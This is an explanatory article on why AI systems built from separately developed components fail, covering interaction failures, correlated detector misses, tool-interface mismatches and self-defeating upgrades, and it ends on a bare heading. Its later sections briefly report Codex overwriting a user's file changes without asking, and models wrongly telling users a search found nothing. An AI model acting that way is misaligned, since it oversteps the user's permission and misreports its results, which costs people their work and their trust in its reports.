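# Why combining separately developed AI components creates new failures, and how to test for them

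## What does it mean to build an AI system from separate components?

Many AI systems consist of several programs that different people wrote or trained. A voice assistant may use one model to turn sound into text and another to work out the request. A self-driving car has models that find traffic lights and models that predict where pedestrians will walk, along with ordinary software that works the brakes. Engineers call each of these a component, meaning a part that someone develops and tests on its own.

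The best-known difficulty in building a system from components is that components that seem satisfactory often do not make a satisfactory system. Both the practice and this difficulty are far older than AI. *Composition, Cooperation, and Coordination of Computational Systems* (Reich, 2016) gives the difficulty as one reason for the growth of system engineering, a term that dates from Bell Laboratories in the 1940s. AI adds components that nobody programmed line by line. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, and its developers usually know roughly how often it is right but not which inputs it will get wrong.

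### A household robot in four parts

Suppose the owner of a household robot says, "Bring me the blue cup from the table." The robot's speech recogniser converts the sound into text and attaches a confidence score, such as 0.94. Its dialogue manager combines the text with the earlier conversation and produces a command in a fixed form: fetch, cup, blue, table. It must also handle "stop" and "no, the other one". The object detector takes the camera image and lists the objects it detects, each with a label, a position and a confidence score. The planner uses the command and the list to compute a series of movements: drive to the table, reach, grip, come back.

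A component is upstream of those that use its output, and they are downstream of it. Here the speech recogniser is upstream of the dialogue manager, and the planner is downstream of all the other components. The interface between two components is what one passes to the other, including the data's format, meaning, timing and stated uncertainty. If the detector measures the cup's position from the camera but the planner treats it as a distance from the wheels, the arm will miss the cup even though the data is correctly formatted. A position from half a second ago is wrong if the robot has since moved. A confidence score of 0.8 helps the planner only if the planner's developers know how often answers with that score are right.

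A small company could build this robot without training most of it. It could buy the speech recogniser, download the object detector, and put its own people to work on the planner. Programmers split up ordinary software mainly because no one can keep a large program in mind at once, according to *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021). Learning algorithms don't have that limit, and some teams do train a single model for a whole task. The paper suggests that the main reasons for splitting a learned system are reuse and the chance to build in what people already know about the structure of the problem. Separate teams can also improve separate parts, and each part can learn from data that would be useless for training the whole. The resulting systems can have many parts. Apollo, the self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, combines 18 machine-learning models.

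### A tax program and an image captioner

Whether good components make a good system depends heavily on whether anyone can specify what each component should do. A specification defines which outputs are correct for which inputs. Kästner and colleagues illustrate its value with a program that computes taxes. One component calculates taxable income, another calculates deductions, and the last writes the text of the tax return. For any set of inputs, each output is either right or wrong. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, only the income component needs repair. Fixing one bug may expose an existing bug in a later component. If every component gives the correct output for its input, the whole program does too.

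Correctness in the tax program is therefore a compositional property, meaning one that the whole is certain to have if every component has it. *Reasoning about Composition Using Property Transformers and Their Conjugates* (Charpentier and Chandy, 2000) calls this a "universal property". The robot has some properties of this kind. For example, if none of its components sends data over the internet, the robot sends none. But "responds within one second" is not compositional, because four components that run one after another and take 0.9 seconds each will take 3.6 seconds in total. Reich uses the word more loosely, for any property of the whole that can be calculated from the same property of the parts. Response time would be compositional in that sense, as mass is. Other properties are not compositional even in Reich's sense. An electrical circuit made of a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor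 has a resonance frequency, which can't be calculated from those of the parts because they have none. Fetching the right cup is a similar property, because no component of the robot fetches anything.

Kästner and colleagues contrast the tax program with a system that writes captions for photographs, which other researchers had already used for experiments in repairing one component at a time. It also has three parts. A visual detector scores the image against a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A language model, which never receives the image, turns the detected words into 500 plausible sentences and gives each a likelihood. A ranker then compares those sentences with the image and picks one. The interfaces are as clearly defined as those of the tax program, but there is no rule for which caption is correct. Researchers built the captioner for a competition in which people judged the captions, and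 people disagree. Even with an agreed rule, nobody would expect the detector to be right on every image; for a hard problem, its developers might be pleased with 30%. They therefore measure accuracy, the share of right answers on a sample of examples. Accuracy is not compositional, so if a detector is right on 90% of images and a ranker is right on 90% of its own test set, developers cannot calculate the captioner's accuracy from those two figures.

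The difference is one of degree. Most software specifications are informal documents with gaps, as Kästner and colleagues acknowledge, but a programmer settling a dispute can in principle write down the missing rule. The robot has components at both extremes. Geometry determines whether the planner's route passes through a wall, but nothing comparable determines what "the other one" refers to when there are three cups on the table.

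### Breakdowns, spreading errors and interaction failures

A robot that comes back without the cup may have failed in different ways. A component may have broken, as when the camera cable comes loose and the detector produces an empty list. Or one component may have made an error that spread through the others. For example, the speech recogniser might produce "blue cap" instead of "blue cup". The dialogue manager then correctly turns that into a command to fetch a cap, the detector correctly locates one, and the robot brings it to the owner. The faulty component is easy to identify here, much as in the tax program.

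Suppose the detector's developers promised a list of the objects visible in the current image, and the planner's developers promised that the robot would pull back and search again whenever its target dropped off the list. Both promises are sensible. When the robot reaches for the cup, its own arm blocks the camera and the cup drops off the list, so the planner withdraws the arm to search. The cup comes back into view, the robot reaches again, and the cycle repeats until the battery runs out. Every component did what its developers promised. This is an interaction failure, a system failure that arises from how components work together, although each component may meet its own requirements.

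The classic example comes from telephone networks, where engineers call the problem feature interaction. A feature is an addition to the basic service. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) describes a subscriber who has both call waiting and call forwarding when busy. If a second call arrives during a conversation, call waiting plays a tone so that the subscriber can switch to the new caller, while call forwarding sends the new caller to another number. The network cannot do both, so one of the features fails. Different developers usually build such features at different times and test each one alone, where it works. Features belonging to different people can also conflict. Suppose Alice's line blocks her outgoing calls to Carol, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy. If Alice rings Bob while he is on the phone, the network must either connect her to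 Carol despite the block or fail to forward the call.

Such conflicts were common. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight ordinary telephone features at Bellcore, a company that wrote specifications for American telephone networks. The specifications contained 37 interactions, spread across 20 of the 28 possible pairs of features. That count covers only the interactions that somebody had noticed and written down.

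Telephone makers do settle these conflicts. Avaya's *Interactions for Precedence Call Waiting* (2012), part of the documentation for an office telephone system, gives the rule for one version of call waiting: the person called hears the waiting tone first, and the system forwards the call after a timeout. Because the rule refers to both features, it belongs to the system rather than to either feature. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, an AT&T document, warns against treating every interaction as a defect. If each way of handling a busy line has a priority and the system applies only the one with the highest, one feature suppresses another by design, and engineers can add a new one without rewriting the old ones.

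It is partly fair to describe these failures as bad specification. Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that one can usually blame a feature interaction on a specification that did not anticipate it. But to anticipate every interaction, an engineer specifying call forwarding would have to think through every other feature that might ever share the line, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

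In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby also rejects the idea that emergent failures are mysterious. He attributes them to ignorance, and shows how they can survive even when engineers have verified everything they set out to verify. The engineers may have shown that components A and B together deliver one property and that A and C deliver another, but overlooked that C can disturb what passes between A and B. Or they may never have written down the requirement that mattered, perhaps because it makes no sense at the level of components, just as "collision" makes no sense for a car's brakes alone. Rushby says the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines because interactions between components might be overlooked.

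### Leveson on safety and reliability

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has built a theory of accidents on this distinction. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) separates component failure accidents from component interaction accidents. By her definition, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function, as set by its requirements. Component failure accidents include failures that cascade from one part to the next, so the category covers the loose cable and the misheard cup, but not the robot that keeps reaching for its cup.

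Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so their program shut off the descent engines, as it was required to, and the lander crashed. Both the legs and the software had met their requirements. This makes it a clearer example than the telephone, where the two features' requirements contradict each other as soon as both apply.

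*System safety engineering* (2014), a review of Leveson's book, singles out her conclusion that "safety is a system property, not a component property". She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A system can have one without the other. A chemical plant can make its product very reliably while poisoning the neighbourhood, and a system with unreliable parts can be safe if its designers made it stop harmlessly when a part fails. Hazard analysis, the method she recommends, therefore starts from the losses to prevent rather than from a list of parts.

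Leveson makes the point more strongly in *Safety-III* (2026), where she compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, so she infers that safety depends on context and reliability does not. This goes a little too far, because her own earlier definition of reliability includes the conditions of use. But the example does show that testing the gun alone cannot establish whether firing it is safe.

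Leveson's distinction between component failures and interaction failures is harder to apply to learned components. It depends on requirements, and Leveson observes that there can be no failure where there are no requirements, specified or assumed. If the speech recogniser must transcribe every command correctly, mishearing "cup" as "cap" is a component failure. If its developers promised that it would transcribe 99% of commands correctly, one such error is within the promise. The robot's failed errand then looks more like an interaction failure, because someone designed the rest of the robot without allowing for the remaining 1%.

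### What the reliability figures leave out

Engineers often estimate how well a system will work by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts. Give the robot a fifth component, a controller for its arm, and suppose that each of the five works on 99% of errands. If their failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes failure in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all five work on a given errand is

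0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.951, or 95.1%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a low battery might disrupt all five components at once. Whatever the dependence, all five work on between 95% and 99% of errands. The figure is 95% if no two components ever fail on the same errand, because the five 1% failure rates add up to 5%. It is 99% if they always fail together. With 18 components, as in Apollo, and the same 1% failure rate, the figure is 83.5% if failures are independent and can range from 82% to 99% depending on how they overlap.

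These figures are sound as far as they go, but they give the probability that every component works. The owner wants the probability that the cup arrives. Write W for "every component works" and S for "the errand succeeds". Then

P(S) = P(W) × P(S given W) + P(not W) × P(S given not W).

Reading 95.1% as the robot's success rate assumes that P(S given W) is 1, meaning the robot always succeeds when every component works, and that P(S given not W) is 0, meaning it never succeeds when a component fails. The interaction failure contradicts the first assumption. Suppose that on one in ten errands when every component works, the arm hides the cup and the robot gets stuck. If we still count every errand with a failed component as a failure, the success rate is 0.951 × 0.9, or 85.6%, well below the supposed minimum of 95%. Improving every component from 99% to 99.9% would raise the robot's success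 rate to 89.6%, and even perfect components would raise it only to 90%.

The other assumption is wrong in the opposite direction. If the speech recogniser is unsure and the robot asks its owner to repeat the command, the errand can succeed even though a component was wrong the first time. Without the two conditional probabilities, the component figures give neither a lower nor an upper bound on the system's performance. Testing the components one at a time cannot measure P(S given W), because that probability describes what happens when they all run together.

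Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about AI practice in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC, the area under a curve, is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They write that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities for separate components, get a tiny number and then ignore the risk. They class a model's benchmark results, including results on safety benchmarks, as properties of a component. In their view, responsible design requires these results, but they are not enough to establish that the system around the model is safe.

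## Why do learned components not combine as ordinary software does?

A developer whose component uses another component's output must make assumptions about that output, such as what it means, how often it is wrong and what the errors look like. These assumptions commonly fail in six ways. Any programmer would recognize some of them, but others arise because nobody can fully specify a learned component.

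### A detector that is right 99% of the time

The developers of an object detector can give the planner's developers a score instead of a full specification, such as "finds the obstacle in 99% of camera frames". The planner's developers then have to guess how the errors are spread over time, and a wrong guess can matter far more than the score.

Suppose the household robot is driving towards a chair. So that a single bad frame does no harm, its planner ignores the chair only after the detector has missed it in three frames in a row. The detector misses it in 1% of frames. Write q for the chance that it misses the chair in one frame if it missed it in the frame before. If only the previous frame matters, the chance that any three consecutive frames are all misses is

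0.01 × q × q.

If misses are independent, q is also 0.01 and the result is one in a million. If misses persist, q is higher, and when nearly every miss carries over into the next frame, the result approaches one in a hundred, ten thousand times worse. The table assumes ten frames per second and a chair that stays in view.

| Chance that a miss carries over (q) | Average run of misses | Chance of three misses in a row | Time the planner ignores the chair, per hour |
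|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 frame | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.004 seconds |
| 50% | 2 frames | 1 in 400 | 9 seconds |
| 90% | 10 frames | 1 in 123 | 29 seconds |
| 99% | 100 frames | 1 in 102 | 35 seconds |

The detector's accuracy is 99% in every row. Its developers calculate accuracy by counting missed frames, so shuffling the frames would not change the figure.

Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same image, so a detector that fails on one will probably fail on the other, and its misses are unlikely to be independent. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, point out that trackers, the programs that link detections over time, usually treat misses as independent. Their example is a car that a laser-based detector lost for three time steps before finding it again. The detector probably lost the car because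 it was far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. A tracker that treats misses as independent, each with a 5% chance, would cut its estimated probability that the car exists from 99.9% to 11%. One that allows for persistent misses would cut it only to 87.5%. Motro and Ghosh built a tracker of this second kind and tested it with three detectors, and it did better with all three.

Perception software can also miss an object for a whole encounter. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated run in which Baidu's Apollo hit a deer that its perception software never detected.

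Whether a car is judged safe can depend on whether its detector's misses are assumed to be independent. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, analyse a car approaching another that has stopped. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more lead to a crash. The detector they tested missed a relevant car in about 23% of images, even after they excluded the conditions in which it was least reliable. The chance of 14 misses in a row would be about one in a billion if misses were independent, but 23% if a miss always persisted. Salvi and colleagues made the most cautious assumption, that misses always persist, and counted every miss of a relevant car as a crash.

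Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, observe that standard detection scores ignore how long a miss lasts. The scores also ignore which driving software will use the detections, although one program may cope well with false alarms and badly with wrong labels, and another the reverse. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found the same gap in written safety arguments. They cite an earlier template whose sample claims include that the vehicle crashes at most 89 times per million miles and that the detector gets 87% of traffic-light images right, with no argument connecting the two. In their own method, they start from a hazardous situation, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic, and work out which sequences of errors would cause a crash there.

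### The same symbol with two meanings

Two components can exchange correctly formatted data and still interpret it differently. Kästner and colleagues give an example without machine learning. One plugin for a blogging program replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast. Another, by a different developer, replaces ":]" with a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag, so the weather plugin finds no tag to replace and readers see "[:weather" followed by a smiley. Each developer had assumed that nobody else was using those characters.

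Language models run into this problem when they search for information through other companies' services. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) queried a people-search service for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. Every reply carried a success code, but the results depended on how the search terms were written. The service returned 28,417 people when the query used its own terms, "vp" and "51,200". It returned nobody when "vp" was replaced with "vice_president". When "51,200" was replaced with "51-200", it returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size limit, because it had silently dropped that condition.

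Li and colleagues sent altered values to services from 27 vendors and found that the response depended on where the vendor had written down the permitted values. The services returned a proper error in all 111 cases where a schema (a machine-readable description of the interface) restricted the value, but failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where the restriction appeared only in text for human readers. Of 721,320 parameters in public interface descriptions, only 15.2% had any limit that a machine could check.

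The team then gave ordinary tasks to twelve language models. For one field, whose description gave a single example of a permitted value, the models chose a wrong value in all 88 attempts. After the team put the full list of permitted values into the schema, the models chose a wrong value in none of 89 attempts. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the company that relayed these calls, and Monid's software raised 110 of the 111 proper errors. The result therefore shows that a checker between two components works when it has something to check, but it is little evidence of how careful the vendors are.

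An incomplete list of accepted values causes a failure that is harder to notice. A car-listing service gave the options for a vehicle's condition as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When the task called for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent "used" all 23 times and received plausible results for used cars instead.

A schema cannot make a model choose the right action. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) describes a small pilot with one model, in which schemas reduced malformed calls but not well-formed calls that were wrong for the task. The model completed no tasks under any condition, so the pilot cannot show whether better-formed calls lead to better results.

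### Doubt that the interface leaves out

A component that has computed several candidate answers often passes on only the best one. Suppose the robot's speech recogniser gives "cup" 52% and "cap" 47%. If it passes on only "cup", the dialogue manager cannot tell that the two words nearly tied. It also cannot use the earlier conversation to choose between them, because it never receives "cap".

Uncertainty can also be lost later in the pipeline, as it was in an image captioner that Kästner and colleagues discuss. Given a photograph of a baby-shower cake made of nappies, the captioner produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had wrongly found a blender, but with a low score, which it passed to the language model. The likelihood that the language model assigned to each sentence reflected only how closely the sentence resembled a typical caption, so the detector's low score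 was not included. The language model ranked the blender sentence only 108th out of 500, but the ranker still chose it.

The people-search service has the same gap in its interface. An empty list can mean that no such people exist or that the service did not recognise a term. In tests by Li and colleagues, 94 runs ended with an empty list because of a wrong term. In 41% of these runs, the model told the user there was nothing to find. In 11 runs the model tried another value first, but none of those attempts recovered any results.

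### Lost history

The robot's detector produces a new list for every frame. If there are two blue cups on the table and the robot moves, the new list doesn't show which cup the arm was reaching for. The dialogue manager can lose history too. If the owner says "no, the other one" and the manager passes on only "fetch, cup, blue", the planner may well choose the same cup again.

A car's controller can brake late when it loses the tracking history of the car ahead. In simulated motorway driving, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examined what happens when the car ahead vanishes from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. Lost tracking history also played a part in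 the fatal Uber crash of 2018.

A language model's history is whatever text the surrounding program sends with each request. When that text grows too long, the program has to shorten it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, describe a resulting failure in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. After Codex had edited several files, the program condensed the record of that work into a summary that omitted the edits. The model then drew up a new plan as if it had just started, and waited for the user. No error message appeared, so the user could discover the problem only by comparing the conversation with the files.

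### Clean inputs in training, messy inputs in use

Developers often train and test a downstream component on perfect inputs because those are easy to get. The robot's planner may have learned in a simulator that supplied the exact position of every cup. The real detector's position estimates might shift by two centimetres from one frame to the next, and a planner trained without such shifts may start a new route each time.

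Researchers working on self-driving cars often do the same. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey of models that predict where road users will go, notes that benchmarks typically supply curated perception results, so scores on them may not reflect performance on the road. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) replaced the correct tracks in a dataset with the output of a real tracker. In crowded scenes, the tracker sometimes swapped the identities of two road users, and the predictions got worse.

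Planners are also vulnerable to errors in their inputs. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate the errors of modern object detectors and used it to stress-test a planner that had learned from examples of driving. The errors raised the planner's collision rate by up to 85%. The test was deliberately hard, so that figure does not describe an average drive, but a test on perfect inputs would have missed the weakness.

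One remedy is to train the planner on the real detector's output. The planner then adapts to that detector's errors, so an upgrade to the detector may make the planner perform worse.

### Heater, fan and window

Components can affect each other even when they exchange no data. Kästner and colleagues describe a home with separate automatic controllers for the heater, a ceiling fan and the windows. The heater warms the air, the fan moves it and an open window lets it out. The heater's developers may have assumed that running the heater for half an hour warms the room. Whether it does depends on the other two controllers, the layout of the house and how air moves through it, so a full specification of the heater's effect would have to cover all of these. Kästner and colleagues quote the software researcher Michael Jackson: "the physical world has no compositionality." The controllers may also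 compete for electricity or for the owner's attention.

None of this requires machine learning, but learning can make it worse. When the robot's arm moves in front of the camera, it hides the cup from any detector. A learned detector may also have been trained only on photographs of tables without a robot arm in the way, in which case the robot's own movement produces an input unlike anything in the training data.

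### How common are these mismatches?

Several studies have counted such problems in real projects. For *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute interviewed 20 people who build or run systems with learned components. They collected 140 cases in which someone had made a wrong assumption about part of a system, and traced these to 232 pieces of information that nobody had passed on. Of those pieces, 36% concerned the trained model. Within that group, 17% were specifications or descriptions of the interface, 17% were test cases and test data, and 14% were explanations of how to interpret the model's output. One software engineer reported never managing to get a description of the components from the data scientists.

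Lewis and colleagues then surveyed 31 practitioners, 15 of whom they had also interviewed, and most rated nearly every kind of information on the list as important to share. But the team had counted only problems that sharing information would have prevented, so their figures do not measure how many problems would have remained with perfect communication.

Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, examined 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with a searchable store of documents. They counted only integration failures, meaning those that developers could reduce by changing how the components interact, without altering the model or other underlying algorithms. They found 546 defects of 18 types, and 77 applications had more than three types. In 83 applications, nothing checked the format of the input to the language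 model. One of these, a program for asking questions about PDF files, treated scanned documents as empty. Forty-four applications managed the conversation history badly, and 26 produced output in a form that the next component could not use properly.

These are counts of applications that contain a defect, and they don't measure how often users ran into it. The applications date from May 2024, and one of the most common defects, prompts too long for the model (85 applications), depends on the limits of the models in use at the time.

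Improving the connections between components fixes only some of the failures. Shao and colleagues gave 1,534 requests to DB-GPT, an application that turns plain-language questions into database queries, and 24% of the queries it produced had syntax errors. Simple correction rules, or a second attempt with the error message included, could fix 26.9% of those errors.

Chen and colleagues studied bugs that appear only when a language model gives a particular response and the surrounding program handles it badly. They started from 32,373 issue reports in four projects: Codex, Google's Gemini-CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. After filtering, they read 3,037 well-discussed bug reports and found 255 bugs of this kind. The largest group, 108 bugs, produced wrong results without alerting the user.

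Their data also allow a rough comparison between components that one company designed together and components that different people combined later. Codex and Gemini-CLI normally run on their own makers' models, while users of the toolkits LangChain and CrewAI plug in many different models. A mismatch between the model's output and the format the program expected caused 39 of the 83 bugs in LangChain and CrewAI (47%), but only 10 of the 172 in Codex and Gemini-CLI (6%). Chen and colleagues suggest joint design as one plausible reason for the difference. Another may be that some toolkit users had chosen small, older models that were poor at following any format.

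### Does ordinary software have the same problem?

A programmer might object that ordinary software has no full specifications either. *Risks Relating to System Compositions*, in Communications of the ACM, supports this objection, calling specifications "always inherently incomplete" and repeating an old remark that a program without a specification "cannot be incorrect; it can only be surprising".

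Kästner and colleagues concede that most real specifications have gaps, and they doubt that the plugin developers could have done much better on their own. If each developer assumes that the plugin receives the original blog post, nobody can safely run two plugins together. If each instead allows for any change another plugin might have made, none can guarantee anything about what happens to the blogger's text. Checking every case is also impractical, because 20 plugins form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. People still divide systems into components, and Kästner and colleagues think this usually works.

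Learned components still differ from ordinary software in what people can do once they find a failure. The blog's owner can remove the conflict by making the weather plugin run first. The search service's owner can add the permitted values to the schema. The detector's developers can just as easily write down the rule that the robot needs, "never misses an obstacle in three frames in a row". They can retrain the detector and measure it again, but they cannot edit it so that the rule always holds, or check the rule on every possible image.

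This also makes it hard to agree on who should repair what. In one case Chen and colleagues report, Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that the program check the file's version before applying the model's edits. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". Across all 255 bugs, users blamed the surrounding program or proposed changing it in 168 cases. Developers accepted such a change in 62 cases, blamed the model in 39, and joined the discussion without settling on either in 116. No developer took part in the remaining 38.

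Even so, developers can partly specify a learned component. Kästner and colleagues suggest stating its goal and the assumptions behind its training data. For the robot's detector, the developers could also publish how long its runs of misses last and the conditions under which they measured them. The planner's developers would then have some basis for choosing three frames or thirty.

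## Can improving one component make the whole system worse?

Yes. Suppose a robot estimates its distance from a chair by averaging the readings of a camera and a laser. The chair is 10 metres away. The camera gives 11 metres and the laser gives 9, so the average is right. The camera's developers then correct its error. The camera now gives 10 metres, the laser still gives 9, and the average falls to 9.5.

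If the camera's error is a and the laser's is b, their average is wrong by (a + b)/2 before the repair and by b/2 afterwards. The repair helps if both sensors err in the same direction, but if they err in opposite directions, it helps only when the camera's error was more than twice as large as the laser's. Testing the camera alone cannot show whether the repair will help, because that also depends on the laser's error.

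The robot's developers can easily fix this by ignoring the laser and using the camera alone. Other losses remain even after developers readjust everything downstream of the upgrade.

### Entanglement and correction cascades

The camera and the laser are entangled, meaning that changing one changes how well the other works. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), based on experience at Google, describes entanglement as a long-term problem in machine learning. The weight a learned component gives each input depends on its other inputs, so when one input changes, the best weights for all the others may change too. The paper calls this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

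Developers can create entanglement by working around an error instead of removing it. Suppose the household robot's detector places every cup 2 centimetres too far to the left. The arm's developers cannot change the detector, so they train a small model that shifts each position 2 centimetres to the right. When the detector's developers fix the error, the arm reaches too far to the right and misses every cup. Any corrections that other teams have trained on top of the arm's may then fail too. Sculley and colleagues call such a stack a correction cascade. It can end in an "improvement deadlock", where making any one component more accurate makes the system worse.

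The detector's developers may not know that the arm depends on it, because in a large organisation a program can read another model's predictions from a log file unannounced. Sculley and colleagues suggest giving users a frozen copy of the old output until they have tested the new one. Someone then has to maintain several versions, and the frozen one goes out of date. Sculley and colleagues argue from experience and do not measure how often upgrades do harm.

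### Correcting an image captioner one part at a time

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) ran such a measurement on the image captioner with a detector, a language model and a ranker. They wanted to know which component its designers should improve first. Building better components would have taken a lot of engineering, so they paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to imitate the improved components.

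People first judged the captions that the existing system wrote for 1,000 photographs. Workers then corrected one component's output by hand. For one photograph, they replaced "kite" with "umbrella" in the detector's word list. The researchers ran the remaining components as usual on the corrected list and asked people to judge the new captions. Since the rest of the system stayed the same, a clear change in quality must come from the correction.

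Workers corrected the language model only by marking sentences that were implausible or badly worded. They did not see the photograph, because the language model does not receive it. They corrected the ranker by picking the best captions from its top ten.

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
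| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the ranker improved the system more than correcting the detector, which the designers had expected to be the best place to start. The ranker comes last, so no later component can spoil its choice. But it can only choose from the captions it receives, and for about a fifth of the photographs none of its top ten was satisfactory. The gains from correcting each component separately add up to 27.5 percentage points, slightly less than the 29.1 points from correcting all three together.

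Correcting the activities alone lowered the figure from 57.8% to 57.1%, a difference of only seven photographs, which disagreement among the judges could explain. Still, the captions got no better, even though people had corrected every list of activities. The language model often could not turn the corrected verbs into a sensible sentence, and produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office".

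The mechanism is clearer in one photograph, which shows a keyboard and a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector wrongly listed "computer" and gave "glasses" a low score of 0.63. The system's caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". The correction removed "computer" and set every remaining word's score to 1.0. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. Nushi and colleagues explain that the language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as improbable and added a person to wear them. Kästner and colleagues point to the higher score for "glasses", which probably got the word into the caption, but they warn that any causal explanation is hard to give.

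Kästner and colleagues also suggest that the ranker may have learned to compensate for the other two components. For example, it might have learned to rank sentences about people low because the language model tends to invent people when the detector makes a mistake. If the detector improved, the ranker would still correct for errors that no longer occur, much like the robot's arm.

Replacing one component's output in this way helps developers find which component is causing failures without first building anything. The full set of corrections cost $1,850. The method works only where people can understand and correct what passes between components. It also simulates a nearly perfect component, which may be better than any team can build. Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of the corrections to simulate a smaller improvement.

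### Losses that remain after retraining

The captioner experiment left the downstream components unchanged, and retraining them on corrected lists might have removed the losses. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) examines whether retraining is always enough. It defines a self-defeating improvement as an upgrade that lowers an upstream model's error on its own test but raises the error of at least one downstream model, even after that downstream model is retrained on the new output. Repairing the robot's camera does not qualify, because retraining would give the camera all the weight.

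Wu and colleagues explain these cases by splitting up the downstream model's loss, its average penalty for mistakes. The split uses four levels of loss:

- L0 is the lowest loss that any program could achieve from the original data.
- L1 is the lowest loss that any downstream model could achieve using what the upstream model passes on.
- L2 is the lowest loss that a downstream model of the chosen type could achieve, for example one that separates two classes with a straight line.
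- L3 is the loss of the downstream model that the developers actually get from their training data.

The gap between the actual model and the ideal one is then

L3 − L0 = (L1 − L0) + (L2 − L1) + (L3 − L2).

L1 − L0 is the upstream error, L2 − L1 is the downstream approximation error, and L3 − L2 is the downstream estimation error. L0 does not depend on the upstream model, so if an upgrade raises L3, it must have raised at least one of the three errors.

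Approximation error can rise even when the upstream model becomes perfectly accurate. Suppose the robot's detector measures the width of an object, and a downstream model learns from examples whether the gripper can hold it. The gripper can hold a cup 8 centimetres wide, but it cannot close tightly enough on a pen 1 centimetre wide or open far enough for a bowl 16 centimetres wide. The old detector mistakenly reports the pen's length, 14 centimetres, as its width. A downstream model with a single cut-off, "yes below 12 centimetres", is therefore right about all three objects. Once the detector measures the pen correctly, no single cut-off is right about all three, however many examples the developers collect.

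The developers could switch to a model with an upper and a lower cut-off. But if their training examples contain only cups and bowls, the data won't show that narrow objects are a problem, and the model will accept the pen. This is estimation error. The same examples were enough with the old detector because its incorrect width for the pen was close to the widths of the bowls.

Upstream error rises when the new output contains less of what the downstream model needs. Wu and colleagues imagine an image model that gets better at separating cats from dogs by representing all dogs in nearly the same way. A downstream model that uses this representation to identify breeds will get worse. Neither more training data nor a more flexible downstream model can recover differences between breeds that the representation has lost.

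### Two upstream models

Upgrading one of two upstream models can make the other less useful. Suppose the robot has two cup detectors, neither of which raises false alarms. One finds china cups, which are 40% of all cups, and the other finds glass cups, which are the other 60%. The planner accepts a cup if either detector reports it, so the robot finds every cup. The china detector's developers then replace it with a model that finds only the glass cups, which the other detector already finds. The new model finds 60% of all cups, up from 40%, but the share found by the robot falls from 100% to 60%. Retraining the planner cannot help, because neither detector reports china cups any more.

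Wu and colleagues call the loss in such cases upstream compatibility error. They hold one upstream model fixed and imagine the best possible partner for it. If M is the lowest loss that a downstream model could achieve with that ideal pair, the upstream error splits again:

L1 − L0 = (L1 − M) + (M − L0).

L1 − M is the compatibility error, the loss caused by the actual partner not being the ideal one. The upgraded detector's ideal partner would find china cups, but its actual partner finds glass ones, so the robot's entire loss is compatibility error. Sculley and colleagues had already warned about this problem in systems that combine several models' predictions. These systems often work well because their models make different errors, so an upgrade that makes one model's remaining errors more like the others' can lower the combined accuracy.

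### A better depth model and worse car detection

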